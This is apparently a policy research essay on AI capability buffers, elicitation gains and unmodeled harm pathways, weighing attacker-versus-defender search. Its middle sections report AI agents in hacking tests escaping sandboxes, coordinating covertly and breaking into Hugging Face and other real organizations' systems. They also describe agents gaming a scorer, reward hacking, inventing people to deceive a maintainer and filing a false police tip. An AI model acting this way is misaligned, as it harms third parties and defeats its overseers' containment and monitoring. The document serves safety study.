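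Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 on the benchmarks chosen, and some were above 20. The gain from a single technique could vary widely by task. Teaching a model to use a set of tools gave a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but made no real difference to translation, although one of the tools was a translator. The highest gains were in the thousands. One of these came from training a model to follow instructions and was measured by how well people liked its answers, which is what the training had optimized.

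These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Their figure of about 9 for step-by-step reasoning was inflated because the large comparison model was undertrained for its size, and newer data gave much smaller gains. A figure can also be high only because extra training does little for that task.

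Still, they can be compared with a buffer. Suppose a developer acts when a model's effective compute reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. This fourfold buffer is slightly smaller than the sixfold one in Anthropic's first policy. An enhancement with a gain of *g* then takes the model to *g*/4 of the dangerous level.

| Gain from the enhancement | Position relative to the dangerous level |
|---|---|
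| 1 (no effect) | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 5 |

By this calculation, a typical enhancement from the 2023 survey would slightly exceed the buffer. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because competent testers already use the known techniques. The measured level therefore includes the gains from those techniques, and the buffer has to cover only gains from later ones.

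Two examples in the survey suggest how much a later improvement might add. Checking every step of a mathematical solution, instead of only the final answer, gave a gain of about 8 over an existing checker. A package of improvements to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, gave a gain of about 6 over an already elaborate method. These gains would take the model to 8/4 = 2 and 6/4 = 1.5 times the dangerous level. But they apply to mathematics and contest programming, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. A gain of 8 in mathematics might not bring a model any closer to helping with a biological weapon.

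A developer also can't simply multiply the gains of several techniques. Two enhancements with gains of 3 each would give 9 if they were independent, but Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when people apply several to the same task. The rate at which new techniques arrive is also unclear. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that harnesses have a large effect on performance, but had too little data over time to say how much harnesses had improved or could still improve. A developer therefore has to guess how large a buffer would last until the next assessment.

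### From puzzle games to hacking

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, show how much a harness can change a result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which preserve private reasoning between moves and shorten long conversations. When ARC Prize set the model to spend little effort on reasoning, the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

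That is weak evidence about harm. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the model sees the result of every move. They don't involve obtaining materials or avoiding the police, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The comparison is also weak evidence of what a careful safety test would miss, because the standard harness deliberately leaves out features that OpenAI's customers already have. A company that tested Astra with the settings of its own products would have started near the higher score. ARC Prize published both results together, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement over time.

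Hacking tests come closer to real danger. In *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testers let models work for longer by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

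Using the lower limit, AISI had previously estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as companies released new models. A rise from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months of new models at that rate. The institute got the same increase by letting existing models run longer.

Many attackers could afford to do the same. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost under $60. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The study warned that such gains could take a model past a threshold that matters for risk.

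It also found that the success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the allowance doubles. That helps to explain why a single doubling helped so little in the other test, since going from 2.5 million to 50 million takes more than four doublings. Differences between the models may also play a part, as AISI found that models released since November 2025 make much better use of a large allowance than older ones.

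Extra computation helps more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. All ten models that attempted the institute's short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the computation limit. But on a set of medical conversations, raising the limit to hundreds of times its usual level added about 0.3 points, and nearly doubling an already large limit on a software benchmark added about the same.

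Feedback accounts for some of the difference. On a benchmark of very hard academic questions, repeated tries added 25.2 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. In the hacking tests, models also learned whether they had succeeded. Laboratory work gives much slower feedback, so these results are a poor guide to how much running a model for longer would add to a biological threat.

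### New combinations

Every gain described so far was in an ability someone had chosen to measure. Buffers are meant to absorb such gains, and a developer who finds the buffer too small can enlarge it or test with a larger allowance.

Suppose a developer measures hacking ability on a scale where 60 is dangerous, and acts at 40 to leave a 20-point buffer. A model scores 30. Someone builds a better harness, which raises the score to 45, still 15 points below the dangerous level. Then someone else connects the model to a new tool, or gets twenty copies of it to work together, making possible a harm that nobody has listed. The model is no better at hacking than before, and no threshold applies to the new combination, so the buffer provides no margin against that harm.

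The compute-equivalent gain is undefined in some cases like this. One of the systems in the 2023 survey linked several copies of GPT-4 to the web and to a laboratory robot that handles liquids. A user could ask it to synthesize ibuprofen, and it would look up the chemistry, plan the procedure and write the code for the robot. A language model without that equipment can't carry out the synthesis, however much training it has had, so there is no *C*′ to divide by *C*. Chemical weapons are on developers' lists, so this danger was modeled, but an unmodeled one could arise in the same way.

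There is also a theoretical reason to expect some abilities to depend on the harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) compares a model that answers after brief reasoning with a harness that has it search step by step. Finding a route between two points in a network is a standard example of a problem that may need many sequential steps. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a harness that simulates such a search can solve problems that no model of the kind studied can solve with only brief reasoning. In the experiments, models trained to reproduce the harness's results without it did worse than models of the same size that used it. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

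An unlisted pathway can open even when a model gains no new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates further training that makes a model's existing behaviors more reliable from training that extends what it can reach. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the one between listed and unlisted dangers. In the ten-step example, the model gained no new skill, yet it went from usually failing a task to usually completing it. If nobody had listed the harm that such a task could cause, greater reliability would be enough to make the pathway practical. Conversely, an existing threat model may already cover a completely new skill.

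New tools and new ways of linking models seem more likely than longer computation to open a harm pathway that testers haven't listed. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that train other models to improve them. The agents mostly used extra computation to refine strategies they had already committed to. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million more tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. This is only one setting, but it suggests that longer computation mainly yields more of what testers have already measured.

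None of these studies documents a new technique opening a pathway to serious harm that was missing from every threat model. They were very unlikely to find one, because they score models on tasks written in advance. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators' threat models will probably overlook some pathways, and that people or autonomous systems may exploit them. That seems plausible but is still hypothetical, and the misuse that companies have detected so far offers little support for it.

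A bridge can also carry heavier loads than its designers expected. If heavier trucks raised the load on the steel column from 150 kilonewtons to 200, its safety factor against yielding would fall from 2 to 1.5. Engineers can weigh the trucks, recalculate the safety factor and post a weight limit, much as a developer can measure a model's hacking ability again. Steel also rusts and cracks with age, but engineers know about both and can inspect for them. Unlike steel, AI models have users who search for new things they can do, and a technique that one of them publishes may work on models whose developers finished testing a year earlier.

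## AI systems that find harmful routes themselves

In the searches described so far, people chose what to look for and used a model to search for it. An AI agent can also search on its own. An agent is a model whose harness gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. Its operator sets a goal, and the agent may reach it by a harmful route that nobody requested.

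### Whatever completes the task

An agent searches adversarially whenever it uses the result of one action to choose the next, even if it doesn't intend to harm anyone. If the intended route is blocked, it may take another just because that one is open. Evaluators may have listed some harmful routes in advance, but the list affects the agent only if someone has used it to train or instruct the agent, or to set up barriers.

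Training can make such detours more common. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt automatically and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it had far more authority over the machine than it needed, and used that authority to change the time. It received a reward, which can reinforce that kind of behavior.

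Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Faulty tasks make it worse. Suppose an agent succeeds by the intended route in 30% of attempts and by an unintended route in 1%. Then 1 in 31 rewarded successes, or about 3%, is unintended. If a fault in the task blocks the intended route, every rewarded success is unintended, and training on that task can reinforce only reward hacking.

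OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but admits that it is difficult to catch them all at the scale of its training. When its staff later reviewed a training run behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack, they found that the model had probed infrastructure outside its tasks increasingly often during the run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

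Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

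OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them found that they could communicate through a shared software store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They took control of some of its live systems, obtained a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories.

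The message board let the agents pool what they learned, so an agent that found the board could start from the results of hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. After one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

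Impossible tasks seem to have prompted much of the search. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)). The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. The generous computation meant for elicitation therefore also gave them more time to look for ways out.

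Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the test's automated scorer. Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for answers to the test, but they had already worked out how to generate those. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. A threat model limited to routes that would actually help an agent reach its goal would have missed this one.

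The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, apparently because the results might be useful to all of them and because they generally tended to help other agents. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze them. They warn that the model made errors they may not have caught.

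### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

The models were doing exercises in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In the most serious incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and in four runs got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude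 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The newest of the three, an unreleased research model, stopped. That is mildly encouraging, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

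Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes milder cases found in ordinary evaluations. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Mythos 5, working on a statistics task, tried to get data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee.

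### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with that model (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

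That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task could not be solved within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

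### Capability, inclination and setting

The developers could have failed to model the agents' capability, their inclination to use it, or the setting in which they used it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly modeled the capability. All these tests existed to measure hacking, which both companies assessed regularly, though only OpenAI had a threshold for it. Cooperation between agents is a partial exception. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although they can't easily tell how much coordination helped overall. A test that scores agents one at a time would not measure what they gain by working together.

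The developers also already knew about this inclination. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier, and The Decoder reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for misaligned systems, and the company had assessed sabotage by its models since 2025. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that the assessment concerned actions that would "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", so a model that breaks into a company to finish an exercise could pass it.

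The setting was the least modeled of the three. Anthropic says a simulated network can seem low-risk because nothing in it is real, and that the company now has to change how it models such threats. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

OpenAI had considered unauthorized network access and built barriers against it, but those barriers did not account for supposedly isolated agents cooperating through a shared service. One team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were. A pathway can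 therefore remain unmodeled even when people in the same company have seen parts of it.

These cases are closer to an unlisted pathway than anything in the companies' reports on malicious users. Breaking into computer systems was a familiar harm, but the developers had not planned for a safety test to cause it.

### Harm before the release decision

Developers normally use a capability buffer after testing a model, when they decide whether it needs more safeguards before release. In these incidents, the harm happened during the test. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so no release decision would have applied to it.

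A larger buffer would not have prevented this. A developer that acts when a model scores 20 on a hacking test, instead of 40, still has to run the test to find out the score. A larger buffer could help indirectly, if the developer responded to an earlier model's score by testing the next model behind stronger barriers. But testers would still remove the filters and allow plenty of computation.

Structural tests can be dangerous too, and engineers keep people away from a beam they are loading to failure. But an AI agent, unlike a beam, can look for a way out of the test environment. A beam also bends by the same amount under a given load in a test as in ordinary use, whereas models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Claude mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. AISI could not establish when its agents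 recognized that their targets were real.

### Few runs and missing safeguards

These incidents support only limited conclusions. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its coding product reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behavior. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The damage was also far less severe than the catastrophes that capability buffers are meant to prevent.

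This reading fits Anthropic's first three incidents best. Someone left a connection open by accident, and Claude used basic techniques on the systems it reached. Claude found the opening almost by chance, although it searched actively after that.

The comparison with wind acting on a bridge fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because wind does not respond to a repair by finding a different weakness. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over the shared software store, and it closed the routes they had used. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

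The small number of affected runs is also only partly reassuring. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so the rate among runs that had a connection may have been higher. Even a low rate can matter when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way out under test conditions, and safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000. With 30,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from nearly 100% to about 26% (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the agents can communicate, one success may let hundreds of others follow.

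Some of these incidents also went unnoticed for months. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not find out until August. The break-in does not refute METR's conclusion, which concerned catastrophes and drew on public use, not testing. But a record with no known incidents is weaker evidence when nobody has yet checked the transcripts.

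## Defenders' search, repair and recall

A developer can search a model before attackers do, using the same prompts, tools and computation, so it could in principle be the first to find any harm pathway that attackers could find by searching. This is the main consideration against the claim that search makes the AI case worse. An ordinary bridge has no attackers, but usually nobody is looking for its unlisted failure modes either, so one can go unnoticed until wind or a crowd triggers it.

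### A race between attackers and defenders

Suppose attackers and defenders search independently for the same pathway, and each side has a constant rate of discovery, *a* for attackers and *d* for defenders. At any moment, the odds that the next discovery belongs to the attackers are *a* to *d*, so they are first with probability

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

If defenders find pathways three times as fast as attackers, *d* = 3*a* and the probability that attackers find a given pathway first is 1/4. With 20 such pathways, attackers would be the first to find about 5.

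The same calculation applies to a structure. If ordinary use triggers a failure at a rate *c* and engineers find the flaw at a rate *d*, the failure comes first with probability *c* / (*c* + *d*). At Tacoma, *d* was close to zero for twisting because the engineers were studying a different motion. If attackers find an AI pathway ten times as fast as ordinary use would trigger a structural failure, and the developer's search is also ten times as fast as the engineers', the odds are the same in both cases, although the AI discoveries come sooner. Adversarial search makes the odds worse only if it speeds up attackers more than defenders.

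Being first doesn't help defenders until they have repaired the pathway. If a repair takes a time *T*, attackers fail to find the pathway during the repair with probability *e*⁻ᵃᵀ, where *e* is about 2.718. The probability that they find it while it still works is therefore

1 − *e*⁻ᵃᵀ × *d* / (*a* + *d*)

The table applies this to the 20 pathways, with defenders three times as fast as attackers throughout. In the first row, attackers take four years on average to find a pathway. In the second, both sides search ten times as fast.

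| Speed of search | Pathways attackers can use if repair takes a week | If repair takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as fast on both sides | 5.7 | 18.8 |

When search tools improve for everyone, defenders still find three-quarters of the pathways first, but slow repairs become far more dangerous. If repairs take a year, attackers get to use nearly all the pathways before defenders fix them.

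### When the two sides look in different places

The example so far assumes that defenders search all 20 pathways equally hard. Suppose instead that 12 of them lead to harms on the developer's list, 8 lead to harms that nobody at the company has considered, and the developer puts all its effort into the 12. Its rate on each of those rises from 3*a* to 5*a* (3 × 20/12), so attackers are first to only a sixth of them, or 2. But attackers eventually find all 8 of the others, so they are first to 10 pathways in total instead of 5.

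The developer in this example would have an excellent record on everything it measured. It would reach 10 of its 12 listed pathways first, and might reasonably conclude that its search was working.

Attackers also overlook things. The criminals in the companies' threat reports mostly reused methods that still worked, so their discovery rate on some of the 8 pathways may be very low. Much like an unchecked failure mode in a bridge, an unlisted pathway that neither attackers nor defenders look for can stay hidden for years until an ordinary user or an AI agent comes across it.

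### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Software security offers the best evidence on how much searchers' findings overlap. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program and has no publicly released fix. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016.

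Outsiders rarely found the same flaws quickly. They discovered and disclosed a median of 0.87% of them over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. When Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as one interval, the share rose to 40%.

The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter survived no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter survived more than 9.5 years. These figures roughly test the race model's assumption of a constant rate. With that average, a constant rate would eliminate the first quarter within 2.0 years and leave a quarter after 9.6. The long-lived exploits fit well, but the short-lived ones disappeared a little sooner than the model predicts.

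*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap in a study of over 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Overall, 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer, with rates ranging from 10.8% in Chrome to 21.9% in Android. In those two products, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two groups found it within days of each other.

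Herr and colleagues measured overlap among people who all reported their discoveries, whereas Ablon and Bogart measured overlap between a private stock of exploits and what became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private searchers may look for different flaws and use different techniques. Fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program unusual inputs, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does.

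Both estimates have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues could seldom count a rediscovery after the developer had issued a fix, and criminals don't usually report what they find, so the true rate may be higher. But researchers watch one another's work and may search a program because somebody else has just found a flaw there. The rate also seems to vary with severity. A bounty company told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had more than one discoverer, compared with 28.1% of those one level down.

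Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for low overlap. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. The difference affects how much a defender gains by fixing one flaw. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, compares a program with 6 flaws to one with 6,000. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the attacker's options in the first program and almost none in the second. If flaws are scarce and hard to find, an attacker who loses one may struggle to replace it. Nobody knows which description fits unlisted harm pathways in AI models.

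### AI tools and the race in 2026

AI has made defenders much faster at finding software flaws. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* reproduces an account by the security company AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve of the new vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. AISLE also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. These counts include only disclosed flaws, not any that attackers found first and kept secret. But experts had been inspecting OpenSSL for years before one defender made nearly all of these discoveries.

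Overlap also seems to have increased, at least among people who use similar tools. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Linux kernel maintainers were receiving duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it took to merge a fix. The kernel's *Security bugs* page now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Neither source gives a rate to compare with the 2017 figures, but a few days is much shorter than the 6.9 years that private exploits used to last.

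Searchers who use AI do not always find the same flaws. In a review of security news, PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated through a shared forum found many flaws that separately assigned agents missed, and the two approaches' findings overlapped surprisingly little. An attacker who organizes the search differently may therefore find flaws that the defender's tools missed.

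Where both sides find the same flaws, defenders are more likely to anticipate attackers but have less time to make repairs. They have to assume that someone else already knows about each flaw, and repair has not sped up as much as discovery. The security vendor Penligent relays Anthropic's statement that about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that defenders are now limited by how fast they can verify, disclose and patch flaws. Duplicate reports take up some of that capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* describes maintainers spending their time pointing people to fixes merged weeks earlier.

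Attacks have not increased in proportion to discoveries. In *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, Joos (2026) cites a count by the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, in which 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities traced to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited. Vulnerabilities in general are exploited at about the same rate, so the low rate may only reflect that attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them.

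Half of the exploited flaws had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days the year before. For about 23%, the first attack came on or before the day of disclosure, so defenders had at most a day after disclosure to repair the flaw first. That percentage excludes the far larger number of flaws that no attacker is known to have used.

### Why harm pathways are harder to find and report

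Software flaws are easier to recognize than harm pathways. A tester who gets a program to reveal a password can see that something is wrong, and the program's maintainers usually know which code to change. A harm pathway runs partly outside the model, perhaps through a laboratory or a dating app, and a tester may see the model do something useful without realizing where it could lead. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand how important this was.

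People who find software flaws generally know where to report them, and some get paid. Anthropic has a bounty program for its models, but it rewards universal jailbreaks, so it mainly attracts people looking for ways around safeguards against listed dangers. Someone who noticed a new kind of harm would have less reason to expect payment, and might not know whether they had found anything.

A defender may also have to repeat even a thorough search. Software maintainers know when they have changed their program, which can add flaws, but an AI developer may not know that somebody else has built a harness or tool that opens a new harm pathway.

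The percentages from software therefore can't be applied to harm pathways. But there too, searchers with different aims and methods may find very few of the same problems, so a developer that tests only for listed harms should not expect to find many unlisted ones.

### What developers have undertaken to look for

The European Commission's code of practice includes two measures that could widen the search. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviors, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties. Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep gathering information once a model is on the market. Its suggested methods include bug bounties, user feedback, and monitoring public forums and known malware.

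The monitoring measure also brings in searchers from outside the company, who may look in places the company would not have considered. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

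However, both measures are in the part of the code on risks a signatory has already identified. The open-ended testing is meant to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", so a company could confine it to that risk and still comply. Unlisted dangers can still get onto the list, because under Measure 2.1 signatories are supposed to consider monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks. An odd result from a biology test could then become a new entry, if somebody recognizes its significance. Signatories report their work to the EU's AI Office, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many entries, if any, have started this way.

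In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a January 1, 2027 deadline for the more specific goal of making its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of participants in its bounty programs combined. It set this goal because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. The Responsible Scaling Policy describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

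Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had met the goal early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties the company ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026, using the same 8 questions about biological weapons and 3 generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

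That result is impressive if it holds up, but Anthropic judged its own work and had not yet published its planned fuller account when it announced the result. The result also shows that the bounty participants had missed a better jailbreak in 23 of 24 cases. An attacker with a similar system might have found one, although Anthropic can test its own filters as often as it likes, while an outsider risks a ban.

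All the questions concerned a danger at the top of Anthropic's list, and each attempt had a clear measure of success. Anthropic now works much faster on some listed pathways. This doesn't directly help with unlisted ones, though it could free human testers to look for them.

### Repairing a model and repairing a bridge

Developers have their clearest advantage after a discovery. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, so a change to the model or a new filter reaches every user at once. Anthropic has prepared a range of rapid responses to jailbreaks and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new or existing jailbreaks. Under Measure 4.2 of the European code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

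A city can also act quickly in an emergency. The Millennium Bridge closed within days, but its repair took about 20 months, and every other footbridge with the same weakness needed its own measurements and retrofit. An attacker's discovery may work on every copy of a hosted model, but the developer's repair also applies to every copy.

In the table, faster search on both sides appears to do little extra harm if a repair takes a week. But a week is realistic only once the developer knows about the pathway and is willing to act. A broad filter blocks legitimate users along with attackers, and withdrawing a model disrupts customers and costs the developer money. A company may hesitate for much the same reasons that a city hesitates to close a bridge.

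### Models nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's parameters loses most of this advantage. It can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Harm pathways in downloaded models are therefore much like the software flaws that Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", meaning that the vendor no longer maintains the product.

In the race model, the repair time *T* is then infinite, so the factor *e*⁻ᵃᵀ is zero and attackers eventually find the pathway in a working copy, no matter how early defenders found it. But publishing the parameters also lets many more researchers study the model, which may raise *d*. They can use what they find to improve later models or warn potential victims, but not to repair the copies already in circulation.

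The European Commission's code accounts for this problem. One safety measure it suggests is to release a model in stages, at first limiting access to vetted users and withholding the parameters. The code also exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is already available for download. A thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker model.

Hosting can protect people from a harm pathway only until downloadable models catch up. Suppose downloadable models reach the ability of the best hosted model six months after its release, and the hosted model's developer blocks a harm pathway two months after release. The block then protects people for about four months, until attackers can use the pathway on a downloadable model that nobody can recall. If the lag were twelve months, the block would protect people for about ten. If it were two months or less, the block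 would not protect against anyone able to run the downloadable model.

These figures are rough, because a downloadable model that is equally good overall may still be worse at the steps the pathway requires. Even a few months can be valuable if somebody uses them to reduce the harm in other ways, such as patching the software attackers would target.

### Closing one route and leaving the pathway

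A quick repair may also be too narrow. Suppose attackers can reach the same harm by five routes and find each at a rate of 0.05 a year, for a total rate of 0.25. If the developer blocks the one route it knows about, the total falls to 0.20, and the average wait before attackers find a working route rises only from four years to five. The developer may nevertheless believe it has solved the problem. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used to reach the internet in July 2026, and within days the agents had found another.

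The engineers at Tacoma Narrows first tried to hold the deck still with cables. The replacement bridge had a different kind of deck, which changed how the wind acted on it. The equivalent for an AI model would be removing the ability that all five routes depend on. That is often unattractive because legitimate users want the same ability. Removing a model's ability to find software flaws would make it much less useful to attackers, but the defenders who found the flaws in OpenSSL would lose that ability too.

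Programmers sometimes repair flaws by accident. Ablon and Bogart found vulnerabilities that programmers had removed while revising code for other reasons, without anyone publicly identifying them as security flaws. The vulnerabilities could still be exploited in older versions. An unlisted harm pathway could close in the same way when a developer retrains or replaces a model, and a later change could reopen it without anybody noticing.

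## What a buffer protects against when the pathway was never assessed

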